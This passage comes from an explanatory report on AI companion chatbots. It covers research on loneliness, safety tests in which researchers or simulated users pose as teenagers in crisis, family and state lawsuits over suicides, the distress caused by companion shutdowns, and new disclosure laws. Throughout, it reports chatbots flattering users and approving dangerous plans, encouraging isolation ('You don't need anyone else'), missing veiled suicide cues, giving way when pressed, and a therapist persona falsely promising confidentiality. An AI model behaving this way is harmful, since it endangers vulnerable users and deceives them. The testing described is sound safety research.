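Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, suggests that companions could be more valuable to isolated older adults than to students, who have many opportunities to meet people. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. But a fall in loneliness is hard to interpret without a comparison group. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, people became less lonely just from answering a daily survey, possibly because they felt someone was checking on them.

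Isolation could make a companion either less harmful or more harmful. A person with no friends nearby loses little human contact by talking to a companion, so the main harm in the French trial might not apply. But the Stanford researchers worry about a vicious circle in which lonely users get enough comfort from a chatbot to put off looking for company. A trial that randomly assigned isolated people to a companion, a weekly phone call from a volunteer, or neither could directly test which effect is larger.

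### What these trials have not tested

None of these trials were designed to study people under 18, although some of the greatest concern is about them. A trial that gave young people companion chatbots might be hard to justify. Researchers could instead follow teenagers who lost access to open-ended chat on Character.AI in late 2025 and compare them with similar teenagers who had never used it.

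The trials also lasted six weeks at most, while some people keep the same Replika for years. None assigned people to a romantic companion. Most used a friendly chatbot or an ordinary AI tool, so they provide little evidence about what happens when someone treats a companion as a partner and stops dating.

Heavy use is another gap in the research. Ten minutes a day with Replika is far less than the two hours a day that Character.AI reports for its active users. Even if ten minutes is harmless, two hours could displace sleep or time with other people. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who already chat for hours and randomly assigning half of them a daily limit.

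A trial could also ask existing users to stop using their companions for a month. Researchers would learn more about such users this way than by asking newcomers to start, and they would see whether participants went back to their friends, found another chatbot or felt worse. Some might lose a comfort they rely on, so researchers would need to exclude people at risk of suicide and let participants return to their companions at any time. The results would therefore be least applicable to highly dependent users, who cause the most concern.

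## What harm to children and people in crisis has been documented?

Researchers test companion chatbots by posing as suicidal teenagers, or having a language model do so, and judging the replies, because it would be unethical to give the chatbots to real suicidal teenagers to see what happens. Other researchers can repeat these tests, but the users are invented. Lawsuits and chat logs concern real people, but there are far fewer of these records, and most give only one side's account.

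People in the United States who are thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have similar lines.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 heavily visited chatbots, including 15 companions and 10 general assistants. One researcher played a teenager in three emergencies with each chatbot, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, for a total of 75 conversations. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

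| Rating | Companions (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Empathetic | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific source of help | 11% | 73% |

The companions did worse than the assistants even on empathy, a large part of what they sell. But the assistants' makers are larger companies and probably had more money to spend on safety, which may explain part of the gap. The typical assistant in the sample had about 152 million visits a month, and the typical companion about 1.8 million. All ten assistants had a published policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companions.

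Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested whether ten chatbots would oppose bad ideas. Clark posed as three troubled teenagers, each of whom asked for approval of two plans, such as dropping out of school or dating a 24-year-old teacher. The chatbots approved about a third of the time (the paper reports 19 approvals out of 60, but its tables add up to 20). The two companion apps, Replika and Nomi, approved more than half the time, while the eight chatbots that acted as therapists approved a quarter of the time.

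All ten chatbots opposed trying cocaine, and all responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But nine approved of a depressed girl's wish to spend a month in her room talking only to AI friends. Three, including both companion chatbots, also supported her wish to join those friends "in eternity" within days, apparently without detecting the reference to suicide. At sign-up, Replika, Nomi and the two Character.AI characters in the test asked users to confirm that they were adults, but they continued the conversation after the user gave a much younger age.

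*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, reports that across several tests, newer chatbots respond much better than older ones when a simulated teenager mentions suicide directly, but still miss less direct signs. This weakness matters a great deal because teenagers often hint at suicide or reveal their thoughts gradually.

### Larger tests with simulated users

Most newer tests have a language model play the user, because one researcher can hold only a limited number of conversations. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine simulated users with problems including depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. Each first chatted with Replika about everyday subjects, to give the app some history, and then went through a series of risky scenarios. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were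 harmful. In the same test on Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful.

Replika did best when the danger was obvious. None of its replies were harmful in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, compared with 47% in the scenario where a depressed user was withdrawing from other people. In the latter, it wrote, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Each rate comes from only a few dozen replies, which an AI judge rated for harm. Its ratings matched human ratings 87% of the time in a check on 250 exchanges.

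*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, is the best direct comparison of companion chatbots and general assistants in a suicidal crisis. The researchers simulated six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts and then with a plan. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. An AI judge checked the conversations for nine kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour, such as confirming a harmful belief or acting as a substitute for professional care.

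| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companions averaged 15.1 instances per conversation and the assistants 5.0. The companions scored 5.4% on the researchers' measure of how often a chatbot referred the user to crisis help, and the assistants scored 82.9%. Grok, a general assistant, did about as badly as the companions, even though it recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations.

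The companions became more dangerous as the crisis worsened. Replika went from six instances of dangerous behaviour per conversation to 18 once the user had a plan. At that stage, 71% of the companions' conversations included at least one reply that glorified or normalised suicide, moved the plan forward or gave dangerous information.

These results for Replika are hard to reconcile with those of Juneja and Lomidze, who found no harmful replies to a user with active suicidal thoughts. The Singapore study used far more conversations, but it also counted more kinds of behaviour as harmful. Six outside experts reviewed its definitions of those behaviours, but their review doesn't show that the judge applied them correctly. The judge was an OpenAI model, and one of the products it rated was OpenAI's. The large gaps between products are probably real, but the exact percentages depend heavily on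 the judge.

General assistants also do badly when judged by a stricter standard. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to write 106 situations involving users aged 13 to 17, and ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 models. The safety criteria covered missed chances to help as well as harmful replies, and the models failed 43.3% of those that applied. The failure rate fell to 24.9% when the researchers added a prompt that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

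The prompt reduced failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But the models still failed in 52% of conversations with indirect signs of suicide risk and about 75% of those involving self-harm. A few sentences in a prompt can evidently make a model less likely to encourage dependence, but they don't do much to help it recognize danger or respond well to it.

### How a crisis response fails

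Doyle illustrates why companions might do worse than the models they run on. Suppose Sam writes, "I won't be around next week, Doyle." The same words could mean that Sam is going on holiday, adding a twist to the story, or thinking about suicide. In a scene on a ferry, Doyle's likely reply is "Off somewhere warm, is it? Take the ticket machine with you."

On a role-play service, much of the talk about death is fiction. Users write battles and funerals, and a character that recommended a helpline at every sad turn would spoil their stories. Developers therefore have a reason to make the model slow to break character, even though that makes it more likely to miss a real crisis. A filter may not help either, because one that checks only for harmful words in Doyle's reply won't find any in a joke about the ticket machine.

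A persona prompt that tells the model never to break character also makes it harder for the model to step out of its role, but nobody has measured how much harm such instructions cause. In the Singapore test, the therapist, bully and best friend characters all ran on the same Character.AI model and scored within eight percentage points of each other, so a character card's wording may matter less than the model and instructions the characters share. Liao, Lim and colleagues write that their data can't separate the effects of prompts, training and product design.

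Agreeing with users causes more visible harm. Juneja and Lomidze classified 91% of Replika's replies as supporting or echoing the user, and under 5% as redirecting the user or setting a boundary. When a simulated user stated an intention to do something dangerous, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. One user with an eating disorder described a harmful plan for the next day, and Replika promised support for it "no matter what". Such sycophancy is especially dangerous because the user may take the reply as approval from a trusted friend.

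A chatbot that responds well at first can also fail when the user persists. In Clark's test, several chatbots raised concerns about a plan and then approved it when pressed. Mock and colleagues compared versions of the same conversation in which the teenager either accepted a refusal or pushed back. Pushing back raised failure rates by 10 to 12 percentage points on criteria about diagnosis, medication and substance misuse.

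OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In a companion with a small context window, a user's mention of suicidal thoughts may drop out of the prompt, and the model could then continue chatting cheerfully with someone in danger.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how conversation length affects safety in ten models playing companion characters, with a simulated user who applied pressure. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one reply to 28.1% with seven. The test covered many kinds of harm, including manipulation and infidelity, so these figures aren't specific to crises.

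The rise also doesn't show that safeguards weakened, because seven replies provide seven chances to fail. If every reply independently had a 9.8% chance of being unsafe, the share after seven would be

1 − 0.902⁷ ≈ 51%.

The measured 28.1% is well below that, partly because some models and situations are much riskier than others. A test of a single reply would still miss most of the failures, since 84% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations began safely.

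### The families' lawsuits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first American lawsuit over a death linked to a companion chatbot. Megan Garcia filed it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida that February. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She also alleged that he spoke of suicide in veiled terms in his last conversation, and that the chatbot continued the role-play and encouraged him.

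Character.AI expressed sorrow over the death and announced new safety features, but it disputed the claims. It argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output as speech. Google, which Garcia also sued, has said it played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue, including claims against Google. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. She also held that Character.AI could count as a product when a claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. This mattered for other families too, because makers of defective products can be liable for injuries in ways that publishers usually aren't. Conway made no findings about what had happened to Setzer, because a judge deciding whether a case may continue assumes that the complaint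 is true.

*Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026. They also agreed that month to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms were not public. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid a trial, so a settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true. Settling also meant that no jury would examine the chat logs and decide whether they were.

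The Colorado suit concerned a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide. Her parents alleged that she repeatedly told a character about her suicidal thoughts, and that it kept chatting without directing her to help. In New York, a family alleged that their daughter attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to the app. In Texas, the parents of a 17-year-old boy alleged that a character had encouraged him to harm himself and expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents over limits on screen time.

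In an earlier case involving a different company, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported in March 2023 that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a character on Chai. His widow said he would still be alive without them. Chai added a crisis message to the app. One of its founders told *Vice* that it would be wrong to blame the group that had made the underlying model, because Chai itself had tuned the model to be more emotional and engaging, but did not say that the tuning had caused the death.

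### The states' lawsuits

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the product encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation, and that some characters offered children mental health advice while presenting themselves as psychologists or doctors. It also alleges that the service is a defective product and that the founders knew the risks. According to the complaint, safety concerns had led Google's executives not to release the conversational model that the founders worked on there. The complaint also quotes co-founder Noam Shazeer saying in a 2023 interview that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can", but this doesn't show that he expected children to be hurt.

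Kentucky accuses the company of breaking the state's consumer protection and data protection laws, LEX 18 reports. The state wants a court order, civil penalties and the profits the company made from the alleged conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Unlike the parents, Kentucky doesn't have to base its case on one child's death. It can argue that the company misled families about the product's safety.

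In October 2026, the state made public many details that had been blacked out in the first version of the complaint. Horwitz reports that the complaint alleges that in 2025 one character insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended a dangerous way to lose weight. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. The complaint also cites a March 2025 email to Character.AI's help centre, in which a user reported that a character had mocked their mental illness and told them to kill themselves.

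If that email is genuine, it matters more than the other examples because it shows that a user told the company about such a reply. It is unclear how the other conversations came about. Users may have written the characters to be cruel, or investigators may have provoked them, though the state alleges that at least some of the users were children. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, but has said it prioritises users' safety.

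Oberoi (2026) tried the service for *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* and could not reproduce the alleged behaviour. This is weak evidence of how the chatbots behaved in 2025, because the company had since added crisis tools and closed open-ended chat to minors, and a brief test can easily miss harmful replies that appear in a small share of conversations.

Within a week of Kentucky's filing, Character.AI sought bankruptcy protection. This usually pauses private lawsuits, but states can generally continue cases that enforce consumer protection laws. Forty attorneys general filed a notice of their concerns in the bankruptcy case. An investigation by several states had identified "potential consumer protection and privacy violations", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).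 A court would still have to decide whether the company broke the law. Pennsylvania has also sued Character.AI.

### General assistants and reports of delusions

Makers of general assistants have faced similar claims. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI after he died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous help in another.

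Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that eight attorneys general are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT. ChatGPT was not sold as a companion, so these cases are weaker evidence about Replika or Character.AI.

Some users have also developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with chatbots, such as believing that they have made a world-changing discovery or that the chatbot is a trapped conscious being. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", which isn't a medical diagnosis. The suspected mechanism is again agreement, since a sycophantic model adds details to a strange belief that a friend might question. Mock and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that repeated validation may reinforce delusional beliefs.

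One of the best-documented cases is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot girlfriend on the companion app Replika. In December 2021 he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. When he told the chatbot he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The sentencing judge said that Chail had lost touch with reality. In the messages, Replika encouraged him, but he was also seriously ill and might have acted without it.

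OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the estimate measures how common these signs are among users, not how often ChatGPT causes the illness.

### Do companion chatbots cause suicides?

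The same problem applies to deaths. Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman's complaint puts Character.AI's users at more than 20 million a month. The suicide rate in the United States is roughly 14 per 100,000 people a year. If 20 million users died by suicide at that rate and the chatbots had no effect at all, the number of deaths in a year would be

20,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 2,800.

Many of these people would have used the app shortly before they died. If one user in ten opened it on any given day, about 280 of the 2,800 would have chatted with a character on the day of their death, and some would have told it how they felt. One would therefore expect a handful of deaths after troubling conversations even if companions were harmless, so one can't conclude from the number of lawsuits that they cause suicide.

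This calculation does not show that companions are safe, either. If they raised the risk by 10%, causing 280 additional deaths a year, nobody could detect the increase from the total, because nobody knows how many users would have died by suicide without the app. Character.AI's users live in many countries, and many are young. Younger teenagers have a much lower suicide rate than adults, but lonely and depressed people have a higher one. If the rate among users without the app were anywhere between 10 and 20 per 100,000, the expected number of deaths would be between 2,000 and 4,000 a year. That range is too wide to reveal an effect of 280 deaths, whether companions caused or prevented them. Some Replika users do credit the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts.

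Surveys of users have a different weakness, since respondents may answer inaccurately. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Only a little over 60% of the group used conversational chatbots, so the rate among users could be nearly a quarter. That is so high that some respondents may have been joking or may have counted replies that merely failed to discourage self-harm. Even a tenth of that rate would mean far more affected teenagers than the lawsuits describe, though the survey doesn't show how many hurt themselves because of what a chatbot wrote.

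Individual chat logs show what a person wrote, how the chatbot answered, and whether it offered any help, none of which can be learned from death counts or surveys. If a child repeatedly mentions suicide and the character carries on flirting, the product has failed, whatever else was going on in the child's life. A court also considers one death at a time, so it can ask whether the company should have foreseen the danger and whether its product contributed substantially to the death, without first estimating the product's effect on 20 million people.

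Such failures could be common without leading to many lawsuits. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share of 20 million companion users would be 30,000 people, and the true share may be higher because people go to companions for emotional support. If chatbots mishandled one in ten of those cases, 3,000 people would be affected.

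Researchers could learn more about causation by testing changes to the products. A company could give a randomly chosen half of its users a better crisis response, the way companies already test new models, and compare how many people in each group contact a crisis line or later report having hurt themselves. No one would get less protection than the product already gives. Suicide is rare enough that even a large trial might not detect a difference in deaths, but it could show whether the new response made people in crisis more likely to get help.

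## What happens to users when a companion is changed, sold or shut down?

A companion's personality depends on its persona prompt, the language model, its stored memories and the service's filters. On most services the company controls all four, so it can suddenly change or end a companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company disrupted users' existing relationships with companions. In 11 of them, a companion or an entire service disappeared, and in the rest, the companion remained but became different or harder to reach. When Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2, for example, users complained that familiar characters had become repetitive and inconsistent.

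Sometimes another business forces the change. JanitorAI lost access to a rented model because of the provider's terms, and SpicyChat lost its iPhone app because of app-store rules.

### What survives a move

If Doyle's service closed, Sam could rebuild only part of him elsewhere.

| Part of Doyle | Can Sam take it? | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Yes, if Sam wrote it; often not, if the company or another user did | Works, but the new model interprets it differently |
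| Stored memories | Sometimes as a file, otherwise by copying them out | Mostly survive |
| Chat history | Often, as a file | Usually too long to use in full |
| Model | Only if it is open-weight | The new service's model replaces it |
| Filters and platform rules | No | The new service's rules apply |

If Sam and Doyle have 40 exchanges a day at 140 tokens each, a year of conversation comes to about 2 million tokens, twice the largest context window that Storychat sells. Sam would have to summarise the chat history, or pick a few exchanges that show the new model how Doyle talks.

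Even with a good selection, Doyle would probably sound different, because much of his manner comes from the model. Members of the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* had mixed success transferring their partners to a new model. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids this problem, since no company can replace it.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexual content from the app. The authority gave Replika's maker 20 days to comply or risk a fine, and later fined it. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that had flirted with users for months now replied, "let's change the subject". Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to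 suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February 1 switch back to the old version.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, but people were also posting four times as much, so the share of posts that were negative is a better measure. That share rose by about 11 percentage points. It had fallen slightly in the same weeks of 2022, so the time of year doesn't explain the rise.

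*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a fivefold increase in the share of posts about mental health after the change, from 0.13% to 0.65%. The forums had 3,072 posts before the change and 9,721 after it, so the number about mental health rose from about four to 63. Some of these users may have been in serious distress, but there are too few posts to show how common distress was.

The change followed a regulator's order, so a sudden decline in users' mental health can't have prompted it. That makes it more likely that the change caused the distress in the posts. But the 3,784 people who posted were at most 0.15% of the 2.5 million users that De Freitas and colleagues attribute to Replika, and users who didn't mind the change had little reason to post.

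### OpenAI retires GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on February 13.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks.

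*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to sort a much larger set of 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 29% mentioned users' rights. A post could count under two reasons. Many people were therefore angry about losing a choice they had paid for, whether or not they were also grieving.

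Both samples consist mostly of campaigners. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Even the larger sample is fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But most people who missed the model probably never used the hashtag, so this fraction doesn't show how many grieved.

The warmth that users missed may also have been partly harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Users called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared the psychological safety of successive GPT models, was the first published study to test such claims.

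### Grief and repeated attempts at repair

When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, a researcher collected written answers from 58 of its users. Many described the loss as a death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another service, according to Do and colleagues.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read roughly 800 posts about the end or disruption of a companion relationship. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the service that ran it. After an update, they believed their partner was still there but the company was holding it back. People who saw the loss as reversible often kept trying to undo it. One user repeatedly loaded archives of old conversations into a chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. People who saw the loss as final were more likely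 to look back on the relationship and move on.

This might mean that a clear ending helps people recover, or that people who were less attached find it easier to accept that a companion is gone. A set of forum posts can't separate the two explanations.

Do and colleagues used software to classify signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 disruptions. They allowed for existing trends and for changes in unrelated forums, such as one about films. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when a disruption began, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

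Distress increased more when users lost something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or the ability to role-play romance. Relative to their earlier level, the odds of suicidal expression were about 46% higher after these changes than after others.

These results probably overstate the effect of a typical update. The study included only changes that cut off users' access entirely or drew a visibly bad reaction from them. Members of a forum about one companion app are also likely to be more attached than the app's other users. The software measures patterns in people's writing and does not diagnose illness.

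### Character.AI goes up for sale

Character.AI, which was losing millions of dollars a month, filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the service running, and that it would close the service if it didn't find one. Chats and subscriptions continued in the meantime. The notice linked to support resources and to instructions for downloading data or deleting an account.

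In an agreement dated October 13, Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney was not buying the app, so users' access to their characters depended on another bidder.

That bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware on November 13. The next day, Character.AI named it the opening bidder for the app and its data, at $10 million. The company wanted to keep its backer secret, but the judge required disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

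Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The court had approved neither sale as of December 5. It was due to consider both on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around December 31.

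### Who should get the chats?

The attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts in Character.AI's data, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale over the privacy of children's data.

Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' data to a buyer. But Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes one of its chatbots that posed as a therapist and told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Someone who believed this might have confided things they would never have told a business.

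The states and the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. On October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia also set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's draft sale contract contained none of them. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 was somewhat better because it included promises by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these would expire when the sale closed. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026)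 reports that the contract also called for a court order that would transfer the chats without asking users again and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations. These were the terms before the auction, and the final ones may differ.

The biggest change came with the auction result, when the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the buyer would receive no accounts or data from users under 18. This would meet much of the states' objection, but only for minors the company can identify. A child who gave a false age at sign-up could still be among the adults, whose chats would go to the buyer. The company defended transferring adults' chats as the only way for people to keep their characters and histories without interruption.

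Some users do want that, while others would want their records deleted. The court could satisfy both by having the buyer ask for consent when someone next logs in, and delete the chats of anyone who hasn't agreed by a deadline. The buyer would probably lose many accounts, because many people had stopped logging in. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least 9 million of the 21 million American accounts were probably idle.

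Jones wants the court to go further and pause the sale of the AI models as well as the chats until it knows how the company built the models. If Character.AI trained them on conversations it had no right to use, removing children's accounts from the sale wouldn't remove what the models had learned from those accounts.

### Notice, export and gradual endings

Companies have tried several ways of making an ending easier.

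| Remedy | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Soulmate gave about a week, and OpenAI gave 15 days for GPT-4o in 2026 | Users can prepare, but still lose the companion |
| Export | Pi and Character.AI let users download their data | The model stays behind |
| Continued access | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for six months | Someone has to pay to run the old version |
| Gradual ending | Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours a day before closing open-ended chat to them | It prolongs any harm the service is doing |
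| Deletion | Character.AI users can delete their accounts | It may not undo training on their chats |

Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned before a conversation with an AI ended for good, and the warning helped strongly attached people most. Their own analysis of Reddit posts found no clear immediate benefit from notice, but depressed language increased more over the following two weeks when a company had given too little notice. Notice also doesn't prevent protest. Posting under #keep4o peaked around GPT-4o's announced retirement in February 2026, not its surprise removal in August 2025.

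The Reddit analysis more strongly supports offering practical help, such as letting users download old chats or temporarily use the old model. After a disruption, the odds that a post expressed loneliness, measured relative to their earlier level, were 49% higher when companies offered no such help than when they offered some. Few companies offered any, so one or two unusual cases could account for much of the difference. In the full set of 30 disruptions, 20 came without adequate notice and 22 without practical help.

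Exporting conversations can make closure harder, as it did for the user who kept reloading old ones. But another user might only want to keep a record of two years of their life. Companies could offer the download while stating plainly that the original companion isn't coming back. Reversals like Replika's and OpenAI's make such statements harder to believe, because users have learned from them that protest can bring a companion back.

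Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose companions whose lifespan is fixed from the start and which end by encouraging users to apply what they practised to relationships with people. They built prototypes but didn't test whether the prototypes reduce grief. In the last conversation, the companion would have to avoid pleading with the user to stay, as companions sometimes do when users leave. Doyle, for example, could say he is retiring from the ferry and wish Sam well.

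Ending a companion slowly is sometimes riskier than ending it quickly. Half of the 30 disruptions had a safety, legal or similar reason, and a long notice period before Replika removed erotic role-play would have given minors more time to use it. Companies in financial trouble may also lack the money or staff for a careful ending. Embodied, which made Moxie, a companion robot for children, shut down after a funding round collapsed, though it released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working. Users are better protected if they can download and delete their chats at any time, because they don't have to rely on a failing company to add those tools in its last weeks.

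## What do laws and safeguards require, and do they work?

Most laws on companion chatbots put duties on the operator, the person or company that offers the chatbot to users, even if someone else built the model. In the United States, the states have passed most of these laws. *SB 5 in Five*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists nine states with such rules, including Connecticut.

| Law | Whom it protects | Status in December 2026 |
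|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | All users | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose AI | All users | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | All users | Signed May 27, 2026; companion duties start January 1, 2027 |
| New York's law on unsafe features | Under-18s | Signed October 28, 2026; starts January 1, 2027 |
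| California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Under-18s | Signed September 10, 2026; most duties start July 1, 2027 |

Because of a gap between California's two laws, chatbot operators may owe minors fewer specific protections in the first half of 2027 than they do now. Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's extra duties towards known minors. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, as most new California laws do. The stricter duties that replace the deleted ones start six months later.

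### Telling users that they are talking to AI

New York has the broadest disclosure rule. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to tell every user that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice appears at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours during a continuing interaction.

California's rule for adults is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. An earlier version would have given all users a reminder every three hours, but late amendments limited this to known minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting. The bill lost some supporters as a result, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The EU AI Act makes a similar exception when it is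 obvious that the user is dealing with AI. An adult in California or France who picks Doyle from a catalogue of AI characters knows he is an AI, so they might never see a notice.

Connecticut also requires disclosure if users could reasonably mistake the companion for a person, as Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* explains. It is safest for the software to display any of these notices outside the chat. If the model has to deliver the notice, a persona prompt that tells Doyle never to admit to being an AI could prevent it from doing so.

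There is little reason to expect that telling users the companion isn't human will weaken their attachment, because many become attached already knowing this. A notice might help the few users who are confused, including some who are losing touch with reality.

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI could also hurt them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that people felt more heard by AI-written replies than by replies from humans, but felt less heard when told that a reply came from an AI. Linnea Laestadius, who led the study of Replika users' forum posts, has warned with Celeste Campos-Castillo that repeated reminders could distress isolated people by pointing out that their one confidant isn't real. This is plausible, but the effect hasn't been measured. A company could test it by randomly varying how often existing users see the reminder, then comparing their attachment and loneliness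 a few months later.

### Break reminders

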